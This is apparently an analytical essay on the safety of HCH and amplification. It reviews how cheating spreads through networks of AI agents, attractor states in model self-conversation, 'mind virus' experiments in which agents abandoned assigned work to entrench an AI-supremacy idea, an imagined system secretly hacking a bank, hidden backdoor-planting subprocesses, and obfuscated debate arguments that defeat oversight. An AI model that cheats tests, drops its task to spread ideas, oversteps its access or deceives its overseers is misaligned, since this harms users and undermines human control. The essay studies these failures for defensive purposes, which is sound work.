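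This is strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread like an error, but much weaker evidence that it forms a lasting pattern. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents who continued in the same conversation kept the habit. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The fresh agent is the better comparison for weak HCH, where every Hugh starts without memories, while the agent who remembers is closer to a long conversation in strong HCH.

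Nothing in the experiments suggests that the spread of the cheat was planned. When the cheater recommended the cheat in a chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. How often agents copied the cheat also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In a tree made of copies of one reasoner, whether a cheat spread would depend on which model, or which Hugh, was copied.

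### What copies talk about when left alone

A model talking to itself is the closest thing we have to a chain of identical Hughs. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and removed the effect of the topic. In the space these numbers define, each model's debates with itself ended in a different region from the other models' debates. The same thing happened when the two copies had no sides to defend and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

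Some of these endpoints are very odd. Ko and Geiping cite a report by Anthropic that over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made of symbols. In an informal experiment from early 2026, copies of GPT-5.2 drifted into designing technical systems, even when the conversation began with rock climbing. When the experimenters forbade this, the copies started out normally but had built a branching decision procedure by the 22nd turn, which looks like self-repair. But when the experimenters also asked them to talk about climbing, they stayed on climbing, though in very technical detail.

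These patterns arose without anyone planting them, and they persisted. They don't show that HCH would behave this way, because a Hugh has a definite question and stops when he has answered it, while most of these models had little to do except keep talking. The attractors weren't always exaggerations. When Ko and Geiping measured the models' opinions in debates without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level rather than becoming steadily more extreme.

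Their results for mixed pairs are relevant to the proposal to fill the tree with different people. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than the endpoints each model reached when debating itself. Claude Haiku moved least and passed on its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Mixing people may therefore break up some attractors, but it could also spread the most influential person's habits to everyone else.

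### Ideas that put their carriers to work

Only a few results come close to showing a process that plans. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They used a language model to write variations and kept those that spread best, which is deliberate memetic selection. Some of the ideas spread through ten meetings between agents, even though each agent forgot the conversation afterwards and kept only its files. The paper gives the same threshold as the model above: an idea tends to gain carriers if each carrier meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on at a meeting.

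The idea often kept spreading while its content changed. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computer systems the agents ran on. The selection process countered this drift by favouring messages with instructions to copy them exactly, which language models can easily do. Human Hughs would find exact copying harder, unless they could pass on pointers.

In one setting, several agents that received an idea about AI supremacy dropped their assigned work, wrote code to keep the idea in place and discussed how to deal with agents that hadn't adopted it. The models could already plan, and in HCH the planning would similarly come from Hugh. But the researchers had chosen the ideas and instructed the first agent to spread them, so the experiment shows how an idea can take over agents that plan, but not how such an idea could arise by itself. Several models refused to take part,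 agents with work to do were less susceptible, and the researchers found no clear success in a real network of agents. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, sees a possible case outside the laboratory in the recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks agents that had departed from their instructions plausibly persuaded others to adopt their view.

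## Do small questions, narrow channels and internal checks keep corruption out?

Hugh will use his intelligence to serve an idea only if he reads it and finds it persuasive, so most proposed defences for HCH control what each copy of him reads. These defences don't stop a copy from misbehaving without an outside cause, so Christiano uses voting to handle those failures separately.

### Voting against accidents

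Suppose each copy of Hugh fails at random on 1 per cent of questions. A caller who relies on ten copies will get at least one bad answer about 10 per cent of the time, so delegating makes the system less reliable. With reliability amplification, in the form of a majority vote among three independent copies, the failure rate for each answer falls to

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent. A caller who relies on ten of these answers gets a bad one about 0.3 per cent of the time. The tree does three times as much work, but it is now more reliable than a single Hugh.

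This calculation suits long multiplication, where sound copies all give the same answer. For questions without a single right answer, Christiano has the three copies talk, propose one action each and vote for every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If one copy has gone bad, the other two must be able to recognise a good proposal more often than chance. Suppose there are 99 good transit plans and one bad one, and each copy picks a plan at random. If the copies can't tell good plans from bad, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.

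Long projects are harder still. Two copies may approve the third copy's first step without knowing the rest of his plan, and then neither can take over if he fails halfway. Christiano answers that the copies must work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also assumes that the bad copy is no cleverer than the others. If two honest humans deliberated with a malicious superintelligence, it could push them towards whichever of their own proposals had a flaw they couldn't see.

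Arguing and voting also leave each copy less time for the problem, so reliability costs capability. Suppose a round of delegation raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of voting lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Undoing the damage from one round of delegation takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting. The system therefore comes out ahead if

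Δ′ > Δ × (log R′ / log R).

Christiano thought this condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

Voting makes errors more likely on questions that Hugh usually gets wrong. If each copy fails 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three fails about 90 per cent of the time. Voting among identical copies also doesn't help against an argument that persuades all of them, and using different people helps only partly. If three people in ten would fall for an argument, a majority of three randomly chosen people will fall for it 22 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven 8 per cent.

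### Making attacks rarer than useful questions

Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification means combining reasoners so that the group is harder to attack than any one of them. He plans to do this by splitting big questions into simpler ones until no piece is complex enough to contain an attack.

Suppose questions of complexity k⁰ are too simple to split, and the simplest attack on Hugh has complexity kᴬ. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the tree can keep splitting each question until the pieces fall below kᴬ and are too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one Hugh. The group can then take Hugh's place in a larger group, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds of this nobody could find an attack that works.

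Complexity in this argument means how unlikely a question is to come up, which isn't the same as its length. Imagine asking Hugh to pick a question at random by any method that isn't actively evil. He might type random letters, think of something from his own life, or flip coins to choose a topic. Half the time, though, he makes up a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with question Q, its complexity is

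k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that Hugh would pick once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Splitting can make questions simpler because one subquestion may have many possible parents. "How many people ride the number 7 bus?" might come up when someone plans a timetable, considers buying longer buses or reviews last year's fares. Each of these gives Hugh another way to arrive at it. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the possible parents of a subquestion Q′, and each has N subquestions, then

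µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The 2 is there because Hugh uses this method only half the time. The subquestion is therefore simpler than its actual parent if that parent has less than 1/(2N) of the possible parents' total probability. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion must then be missing about log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about where it came from.

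If a subquestion has 64 equally likely parents, it is at least twice as likely as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. With only eight, the formula allows the subquestion to be two bits more complex than its parent. A subquestion that quotes a whole manifesto also fails the test, because anyone who reads it can guess the question it came from.

The drawback of Christiano's five-bit condition is that it requires every subquestion to hide some of its purpose. The more strictly a tree meets the condition, the less each Hugh can rely on noticing that something is wrong with the overall task. Similarly, language models that refused harmful tasks accepted most of the same tasks in pieces because the pieces didn't reveal their purpose.

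Christiano said of his formula, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He thought a better definition would require any small set of subquestions to have a much larger set of possible parents. This would rule out attractors such as the very sad text, where a small set of messages keeps producing more of itself. Nobody has shown that the questions people actually ask have this property.

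### A hundred million questions

The plan also needs the simplest questions to be safe. Christiano considers a thoughtful AI researcher who has heard about every known danger, and asks how many random questions we would have to try before finding one that corrupted him. Ten people who each made up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about two million a year. Christiano guesses that a little deliberate effort would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If so, a year of their work would find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random questions.

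He would be surprised if a search on that scale found an attack on a careful person. He felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ questions (27 bits). He felt pretty unsafe at 10³⁰ (100 bits), and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These are one researcher's intuitions, and nobody has run the search.

Even if 10⁸ random questions contained no attack, we could only be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 10⁸ are attacks. A tree of 1.1 billion copies that received similar questions could still meet about 33 attacks. If splitting had to get from 100 bits to 27 in ten levels, it would also have to remove more than seven bits per level on average.

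Testing is more convincing if each node can receive only a fixed list of inputs, since the developers can then check all of them. Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight, in contrast to high-bandwidth oversight, where a person may receive any request in ordinary language and spends between 15 minutes and a day on it. Checking 10⁸ inputs at one every 30 seconds would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but which a large company could afford. Checking 10³⁰ inputs this way would be infeasible.

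The inputs have to be tiny. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, 10⁸ possibilities can cover ten words of typical English, but only two words if any combination from a 10,000-word vocabulary is allowed, or about six pixels of a grey picture with 16 shades. The philosophy student who studied adversarial questions reported that Christiano put the length of a surely safe message at about six common English words.

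A limit on each message isn't enough, because Hugh's input includes everything he reads while he works on a question. If his question and ten replies each come from a list of 10⁸, he could face 10⁸⁸ combinations, far beyond the level at which Christiano felt unsafe. If he read only one question and two replies, each would have to come from a list of about 460 to keep the total at 10⁸. Hugh would have to pass most replies to fresh copies of himself without reading them.

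### Answering a letter that nobody reads

Christiano's method for working this way is meta-execution. The system stores the user's question as a tree of short messages, each containing text and pointers to other messages or to copies of Hugh. Each Hugh sees only a few of these messages and decides whether to follow a pointer, start a fresh copy, send a message to a copy, or reply and finish. Every step uses part of a fixed budget, for example a billion operations for the whole task, and Hugh has to give part of his share to anyone he asks for help.

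In one of Christiano's examples, an agent fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose Hugh has this weakness and a lobby group puts the phrase in a letter to the transit authority. One copy of Hugh receives a pointer to the list of words in the sentence. Other copies have each seen one word and can answer questions about that word. Together they gradually build a description of the meaning, such as "[x] is not doing [y]", where x and y are further pointers, so the tree can use the sentence without any copy having read it.

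A copy might still think of the phrase while putting the meaning into his own words. Christiano therefore wants the copies to vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't force an unusual phrase to appear. Voting could then handle the few cases where it appears by chance. If a phrase as common as "one more" made Hugh fail, Christiano would accept that the method couldn't help.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because somebody has to judge them. A Hugh could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], rather than whether the argument feels convincing, and have other copies look at each part. Christiano thinks people can find such procedures, and that they would often be more accurate than relying directly on intuition. But an attacker might construct an argument that convinces Hugh, and that still convinces him when he examines a summary of how he judged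 it, and again when he examines how he judged the summary. More rounds of amplification wouldn't help against such an argument. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called misleading.

A reader, Donovan, asked whether splitting up the work mainly makes the tree more capable, while handling messages in this indirect way makes it more secure. The solitaire example fits that view, since a tree that passed whole sentences around would fail however well it divided the work.

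Christiano spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it. He later wrote in a note on his proposal that the basic approach to security still seemed plausible but that "meta-execution on its own can't work". He had also warned that it would be hard to tell whether the method improved security at all. Years later, a commenter searched an alignment forum for the two terms and found one passing mention in three years. Researchers seem to have left the idea unfinished without refuting it.

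Meta-execution protects Hugh better than it protects the tree. Ought points out that a system with recursion and pointers can run any program, so a hostile program could be hidden behind the pointers while each copy of Hugh carries out a few of its steps. The program would run even though no copy read anything that could corrupt him.

### Skills that don't come apart

Small inputs also prevent the tree from using many of Hugh's abilities. Wei Dai's example is translation. A good translator has learned from many examples how English phrases correspond to French ones, but can use that knowledge only by looking at a sentence and translating it. If each copy sees only two or three words, none can use it.

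Christiano proposes to split the task anyway and accept the loss. The translations will get worse, and after enough rounds the tree may contain no knowledge of French and only recommend that the user consult a dictionary. He describes the person in the tree as an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He cares whether enough copies of this overseer could still learn French from dictionaries, old translations and human experts, but nobody knows whether they could.

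When Wei Dai pressed him for details, Christiano sketched how the tree could work out the meaning of a sentence. A copy considers every way of cutting the sentence in two, asks for the likely meanings of each part, and then asks which pairs of meanings fit together. Wei Dai's test sentence has 20 words, so it can be cut in 19 places. If the copies cut every piece down to single words without reusing any answers, they would need 3¹⁹ calls, or about 1.2 billion. If they reuse answers, there are only 210 different phrases, but each may need many more questions about grammar and context.

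This method replaces the translator's intuition with a theory of language. Wei Dai asked what would happen if linguists were wrong about something. Every copy of Hugh would then make the same mistake, and voting wouldn't catch it. The tree is also harder to correct than a neural network. Training adjusts all of a network's connections at once, but if a customer sends back a bad translation, it is hard to tell which Hugh in a huge tree of questions should have done something differently. Christiano would add the bad translation to a store of past experience and have later copies consult it.

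It may be possible to split some skills that look indivisible. In a game Saunders describes in the same essay, two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two edges of the left ear meet at 60 degrees, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could probably classify images by following such claims in reverse. A commenter replied with photographs of two people who look alike. We can learn to tell them apart without being able to say how, so an honest debater wouldn't know which claims to make.

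Wei Dai's larger concern was that helpfulness may be a skill of this kind. The tree could try to learn it from people outside, but the original difficulty would return. Long questions may corrupt those people, so that the tree learns from corrupted teachers, while short questions won't get it the information it needs. He imagined asking such a system to make some money and finding that it had secretly hacked into his bank, because it hadn't learned that he would object.

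Christiano would count the hacking as a lack of competence rather than a lack of corrigibility, and he thought the system could probably avoid such an easy case. He doesn't expect the small-input Hugh to understand people well at the start. He hopes for a starting point that does no harmful optimization and gets better at understanding people as the tree grows. This answer is coherent, but it gives up much of the reason for using a human. Saunders concluded that with small inputs the AI no longer learns from humans how to reason. Humans instead have to work out explicit rules of reasoning for it to learn, which made him more nervous about the whole approach.

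One commenter on the essay suggested using a tree with large inputs to write those rules. A tree of 10²⁰ copies might be almost certain to encounter an attack, while one of 10¹⁵ might avoid it and still be clever enough to write the rules. But if the large inputs did corrupt the smaller tree, its rules might contain the same attack, and the people checking them would then read it.

### Rulebooks

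The philosophy student preferred to keep Hugh's abilities and restrict his topics. Besides banning unconstrained searches over computations, Hugh's rulebook could require him to respond "unable to safely answer this question" to any question about politics or decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Politics includes the ideologies that have converted people in the past, and the threats about simulated torture come from decision theory. The student thought the developers wouldn't have to foresee every dangerous question, since they could ban whole topics and accept a less useful system.

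A critic asked what HCH could still do if it had to avoid politics and difficult problems in decision theory. It couldn't help with moral and social progress, which can hardly avoid politics, even though people worry that technology is advancing faster than our wisdom. Nor could it help users when a rival or a possible partner confronted them with a difficult decision theory problem. HCH was supposed to represent a person's enlightened judgement, and these are among the questions where judgement matters most.

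The student accepted the loss of politics, because he thinks people reason hopelessly badly about it and would leave it to a more advanced system that HCH helps to build. Decision theory worried him more, because designing that system may require some of it. He pointed out that careful people have made progress in the field while avoiding its hazards, but admitted that this answer was inadequate.

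Small inputs make the rulebook harder to follow. A Hugh asked which neighbourhoods should lose their bus routes can tell that the question is political, but a Hugh who sees only "Which of these two routes has fewer riders?" will answer it. The tree could therefore settle the political question through a series of harmless-looking ones. The rule would prevent this only if someone near the root recognised the subject. A Hugh who sees the whole question can apply the rule, but he is also exposed to any attack the question may contain.

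### Limits on spreading and inspectors

Another reason the student recommended narrow channels between nodes is that they keep the damage from a corrupting argument local. If one copy comes across such an argument in his own research, he can't fit all of it into a short reply to his caller. But the tree has to be larger to make up for the short messages.

A commenter objected that the first 280 characters only have to get the caller to ask another question, whose answer can carry the next part of an argument meant to convert him. Short messages make the process slower and give the caller more chances to stop. They protect him fully only if the total amount he can read is also limited.

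Other copies could also read each node's working notes and remove any node that shows signs of corruption. The student called this thought policing, and estimated that one inspector per node would roughly double the work. Another commenter argued that HCH was never meant to be efficient and could spend over 99 per cent of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other.

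An inspector who reads the notes of a corrupted Hugh may also read the argument that corrupted him. If the inspector is another Hugh, he will find it just as persuasive, so he would need to examine the notes in small pieces or hear a warning first. Saunders suggested that two AI debaters could argue over whether a question was too manipulative for Hugh to see. That would help if the debaters could describe the danger without passing it on and couldn't manipulate the judge.

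Inspectors may be able to keep up with an equally capable attacker. If the attacker writes many messages and sends the one that seems most likely to manipulate Hugh, an inspector with the same abilities should also be able to predict its effect. This argument fails against a cleverer attacker, and it assumes that the inspector can understand what the node was doing. Inspection is also less useful when a well-meaning Hugh deceives the user for a good cause, because an inspector with the same values may read the notes, agree with the deception and let the answer through.

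### An attacker who can search

The student's defences are designed for dangers that arise by accident. They may not hold against the hostile AI his critic imagined, which searches for innocent-looking messages that will lead some Hugh to come up with the harmful question himself.

Christiano's measure gives an idea of how strong an attacker would have to be. An attacker that can try a trillion messages on a good model of Hugh applies 40 bits of selection. It can expect to find an attack that would turn up once in a trillion random questions, even if Hugh has passed a test of a hundred million random questions. Reaching 100 bits by trial and error would take about 10³⁰ attempts, but an attacker that understands Hugh wouldn't have to guess at random.

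If each Hugh can receive only inputs that the developers have checked, the attacker can't find a message that corrupts an individual copy, because none of the allowed inputs does. It would have to look for flaws in how the copies work together. Splitting up tasks is a lot like programming, and programmers make mistakes. A letter to the transit authority could exploit such a mistake, so that the copies produce the answer the attacker wanted even though every Hugh follows his instructions correctly.

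## Can the tree know everything a hidden agent inside it knows?

Controlling what Hugh reads doesn't help if the harm comes from how the copies' answers combine, because no single copy sees that harm. Christiano's deepest reply to the worry about hidden agents is his hope that a large enough tree would understand anything that formed inside it. If one part were planning to trick the rest, the tree could then describe the plan to anyone who asked, so this reply doesn't rely on keeping hidden agents out.

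Christiano (2019) calls this property ascription universality in *Towards formalizing universality*. A question-answering system has it if it is at least as well informed as any simpler computation it is asked to judge. Christiano considers this definition preliminary.

### What does a program believe?

Christiano finds out what the tree believes by asking it. That won't work for a hidden process, which may lie or have no way to answer, so he allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to every other computation. If a chess program makes a move, we can assume it is trying to win and infer what it thinks of the position. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, we can say it knows the number is prime. We can also attribute beliefs to one part of a program.

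It is reasonable to attribute beliefs to a process as long as the attribution doesn't do the hard work of making them accurate. A program that answers "yes" to everything will answer correctly when asked whether Fermat's last theorem is true, but it would be silly to say that it knows the theorem. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the vaguest part of his definition, but he doesn't have to pick the correct interpretation of a process because he wants the tree to do at least as well as all of them. Crazy interpretations are easy to beat, because a process is hard to beat only if it has done real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

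### When one set of beliefs dominates another

We can't require the tree to be more accurate than the process on every question. Someone who learns that there is a festival tomorrow will rightly expect more bus passengers, and will be further from the truth than an ignorant forecaster if it rains. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer would trust. The beliefs E₁ dominate the beliefs E₂, from the viewpoint E, if

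E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ.

E denotes the expectations of an observer, such as the tree's user, E₁ those of the tree, and E₂ those of the process the tree is judging. X can be any bounded quantity, such as one that equals 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. Φ is information about what the tree and the process believe, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the user's estimate of X after she learns Φ, and the right side is what she then expects the tree's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, she adopts the tree's estimate whatever she hears about the process.

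(Roughly, Φ is suitable if it is simple to define and someone could confirm it from finitely many beliefs, each known only approximately. This is meant to avoid paradoxes in which a belief refers to itself.)

For example, let X be 1 if the council closes a bridge tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. A forecasting program inside the tree has read the council's schedule of works, which lists the closure, so E₂[X] = 1. The rest of the tree hasn't read it, so E₁[X] = 0.5. The user knows where the program gets its information and trusts the schedule completely, so when she learns both estimates, she expects the bridge to close. The left side is therefore 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the tree doesn't dominate the program. If the tree examines the program, finds the schedule and raises its estimate to 1, the two sides are equal. Dominance requires them to be equal for every question, including questions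 about the program's own plans.

No fixed tree can dominate every process, because there is always a more complicated one. Christiano therefore lets the tree grow with the process it judges. A family of trees is universal if each computation is dominated by the tree of the matching size. He would like a tree with a budget of kn to dominate any tree with a budget of n, for some constant k. If k were 10, judging a tree of 1.1 billion Hughs would take 11 billion. The scheme would be useless if the required budget grew much faster than n.

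Plain HCH probably doesn't know everything that a hidden agent inside it knows. One version Christiano has in mind gives the larger tree advice, defined as the most helpful possible text of a certain length. The definition assumes that a perfect search supplies this text, but a real system would have to find it.

### Catching a plot

Suppose a program inside the tree designs new ticket machines for the transit authority and includes a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of them later. If the program planned this and has good reason to think the backdoor will work, we can reasonably attribute that belief to it. A tree that dominates the program must also know about the backdoor, and an honest tree will report it. If the tree finds nothing wrong, the user has no reason to expect trouble, even if she learns that the program was scheming. In the comments on his post, Christiano said that the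 program would have no expected advantage in identifying an attack that the tree had missed.

The program can still win by luck if it relies on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that turns out to be true. A search through many programs may well find one that is lucky in the right way, and Christiano answers that the tree should then dominate the whole process, including the search. Oversight then takes much more computation. A tree that checks the winner of a search through a trillion dispatching programs would have to be large compared with the search, even if the winner is tiny.

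The same argument is meant to cover ideas that nobody designed. Christiano expects that memetic selection in a large enough group of people might produce systems "that could be said to have 'beliefs'", and he wants a universal tree to dominate those as well. An idea that spread by exploiting one of Hugh's weaknesses contains information about that weakness, even if no copy of Hugh described it, so the tree would have to know about the weakness too.

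Christiano has also sketched how a tree could use this property to check its own work. Before a node returns an answer, a somewhat larger tree looks for the best argument that the work behind the answer is harmful and decides whether that argument is right. The check runs three times, and if at least two runs find a problem, the caller gets a blank instead of the answer. The checking trees filter their own answers the same way.

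Suppose a tree is corrupted in one run in a million, and a checking tree ten times the size is corrupted ten times as often. If failures are independent, at least two of the three checks will be corrupted only about three times in ten billion. Majority voting works better here than it did for Hugh's ordinary questions, because "is there a problem?" has only two answers. Voting still can't handle a question that corrupts every copy of Hugh. For that case, Christiano relies on universality. He hopes that whatever corrupted the work "knows" how it did so, and that the checkers would then know too.

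This argument covers only what a process already knows. A program that prints 1 for a very long time and then prints 0 doesn't have to contain any belief that the 0 will come, or about when. A dispatching program could contain a rule that does harm in some situation it has never met or considered, and a tree that knew everything the program knew would still miss the danger.

### Judged from whose viewpoint?

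Dominance depends on the observer. Christiano gives the example of Google engineers who believe the AI they built serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. He doesn't think this is necessarily a big problem, since people can disagree this way about any product.

The definition also requires the tree to know everything the observer knows. A commenter pointed out that if the user thinks of a random number and tells nobody, no tree can satisfy the formula for that number. That failure is harmless, but the observer can also be mistaken. Suppose the tree gives whatever answers the user finds most convincing, and she trusts them over everything else, including her own opinions. From her viewpoint the tree is universal, even if its answers are convincing for bad reasons.

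Christiano knows that dominance guarantees only what we expect, not what will happen. He thinks this should be enough, because people work on AI safety out of concern that something bad will happen, and a technique that removes the grounds for that concern has dealt with the problem they started from. He would still keep looking for new reasons to worry. His argument is reasonable if the observer is careful, but it makes universality only as reliable as her judgement.

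The dependence on a viewpoint becomes a bigger problem when each Hugh is limited to very small inputs as a defence. The limits exclude skills such as translation, so an observer who knows French knows things the tree doesn't, and the tree isn't universal from her viewpoint. Christiano doubts that removing the limits would make the tree universal, because some arbitrarily complex messages would probably lead the people who read them to behave badly.

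Christiano suggests judging such a tree from an equally limited viewpoint, and then arguing that this viewpoint is good enough. When a commenter asked why anyone should trust it, he compared it to being told that you would expect good results from an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have seen coming, but he thought you should be pretty happy overall. The comparison is less reassuring if the missing knowledge is about people, because someone who knows little about manipulation is badly placed to judge whether the tree is safe from it.

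Christiano regards his definition's dependence on a viewpoint as a flaw. A better definition would probably say directly when a belief is justified, but philosophers have long worked on similar questions without making enough progress for his purposes.

### Methods that work for no known reason

The tree can't ignore methods it doesn't understand. Suppose a process searches through simple programs, keeps one that has predicted past data well, and uses it on new cases. We have good reason to trust that program's predictions even if nobody can explain them. A universal tree therefore has to know everything the program implies about the world, not only its final answer.

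Christiano considers several kinds of program. The easiest case is a program that reasons in steps people can follow. It might assume that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, and use this to deduce what cards he holds. The tree can follow the same steps, check how well the assumption explains past games, and conclude that it is probably true. It can then reproduce the rest of the program's reasoning.

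A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, we might say the program has detailed beliefs about them, but it stores only the positions of atoms. The tree has to find a rule that connects patterns of atoms with people. It could search for rules that explain known facts about Alice and Bob, and Christiano hopes this search won't be much harder than the one that found the simulation.

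Christiano's strangest example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table of numbers to maximise some quantity, subject to certain constraints, and reads its forecast from one corner. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but nothing in the program indicates which. The other entries may contain accurate beliefs, which only someone who had discovered the correspondence could read. Christiano thinks a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner would probably discover it, because a single correspondence could explain both the constraints and the program's success. He calls this discussion pretty speculative.

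He is more hopeful about a program that designs another program by reasoning, because a tree that understands the designer also understands why the designer expects the new program to work. He worries most about opaque computation that "just works". The argument is weakest for this kind of computation, which is a problem because blind search produces it and is also the most likely source of a mesa-optimizer.

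For real systems, Christiano considers letting the tree consult the data that trained a neural network, use tools that show what the network is computing, or train alongside the network. He thinks none of these variants would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms, even if the ideal version were.

### An argument with no visible flaw

Almost two years later, experiments with debate revealed a more specific obstacle. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people argue for opposing answers to physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. They had hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the mistake in a false argument, however long the argument was.

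A method from formal logic shows how it works. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F, that a new tram line will pay for itself. She picks another claim, A, that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, such as "ridership will double in ten years". She then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Exactly one of her assertions is therefore false, and nobody knows which because nobody knows whether A is true.

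Alice can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. Her opponent, Bob, may be sure that the tram line will lose money, but neither he nor Alice can say where her argument fails. A judge who checks ten assertions at random has about a one per cent chance of finding the false one.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a true conclusion may also depend on 1,024 steps that all have to be right. When an honest debater presents such an argument, a dishonest opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments in which the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about individual steps, and they thought this was probably unreasonable. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws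 in the dishonest arguments.

The same thing can happen in HCH without any debaters. In the comments, Barnes explained that the equivalent for amplification is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. One tree may split a question badly and get the wrong answer while another splits it well and gets the right one. Barnes said we can't always tell which is which without unpacking the entire tree.

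Experts often know things for reasons they can't break into small steps, which is a problem for universality. An experienced physicist may see at once that an approach won't work, while the only argument a layperson could follow may be enormous and have little to do with how the physicist knows. If a process inside the tree has such knowledge, the tree may be unable to reconstruct it from steps that Hugh can check. The process could know that its plan will fail while the tree has only a long argument for the plan, with no step that looks wrong. Inspecting the nodes wouldn't reveal a culprit, because the process itself needn't know which step is false.

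Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can rely on an argument only if it is short enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier task than finding the mistake. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and continue until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted, and bigger errors earn her more.

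Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is wrong by about one point. Bob can therefore keep her reward to almost nothing without finding the flaw.

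The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. Suppose Alice's claim is true and needs all ten subclaims. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one of them is false but he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is only ten points too low, yet he has denied her whole claim. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. A small ρ means a robust argument. ρ is 10 for a claim that needs all ten subclaims, but only 4 for a claim that needs support from a majority of many studies and has it from two-thirds of them.

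An honest Alice with a stable argument can win if she can answer every subclaim in it. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of safety by rejecting any conclusion that depends on an unstable argument. This is useful against a deceptive process but falls short of universality, because Bob can say he is unsure and avoid being fooled without learning what Alice knows.

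The proof of this guarantee shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but its procedure for constructing him can't be run because it needs the true answers. His size grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error.

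### How much checking is enough?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that the claim depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses, or picks one to examine. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

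Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, which is true if a majority do. If it is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Each time Bob checks one of the 66 papers at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. After ten checks, the chance is about 95 per cent. But if Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error overturns the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The new rules don't allow her to rely on such a narrow majority.

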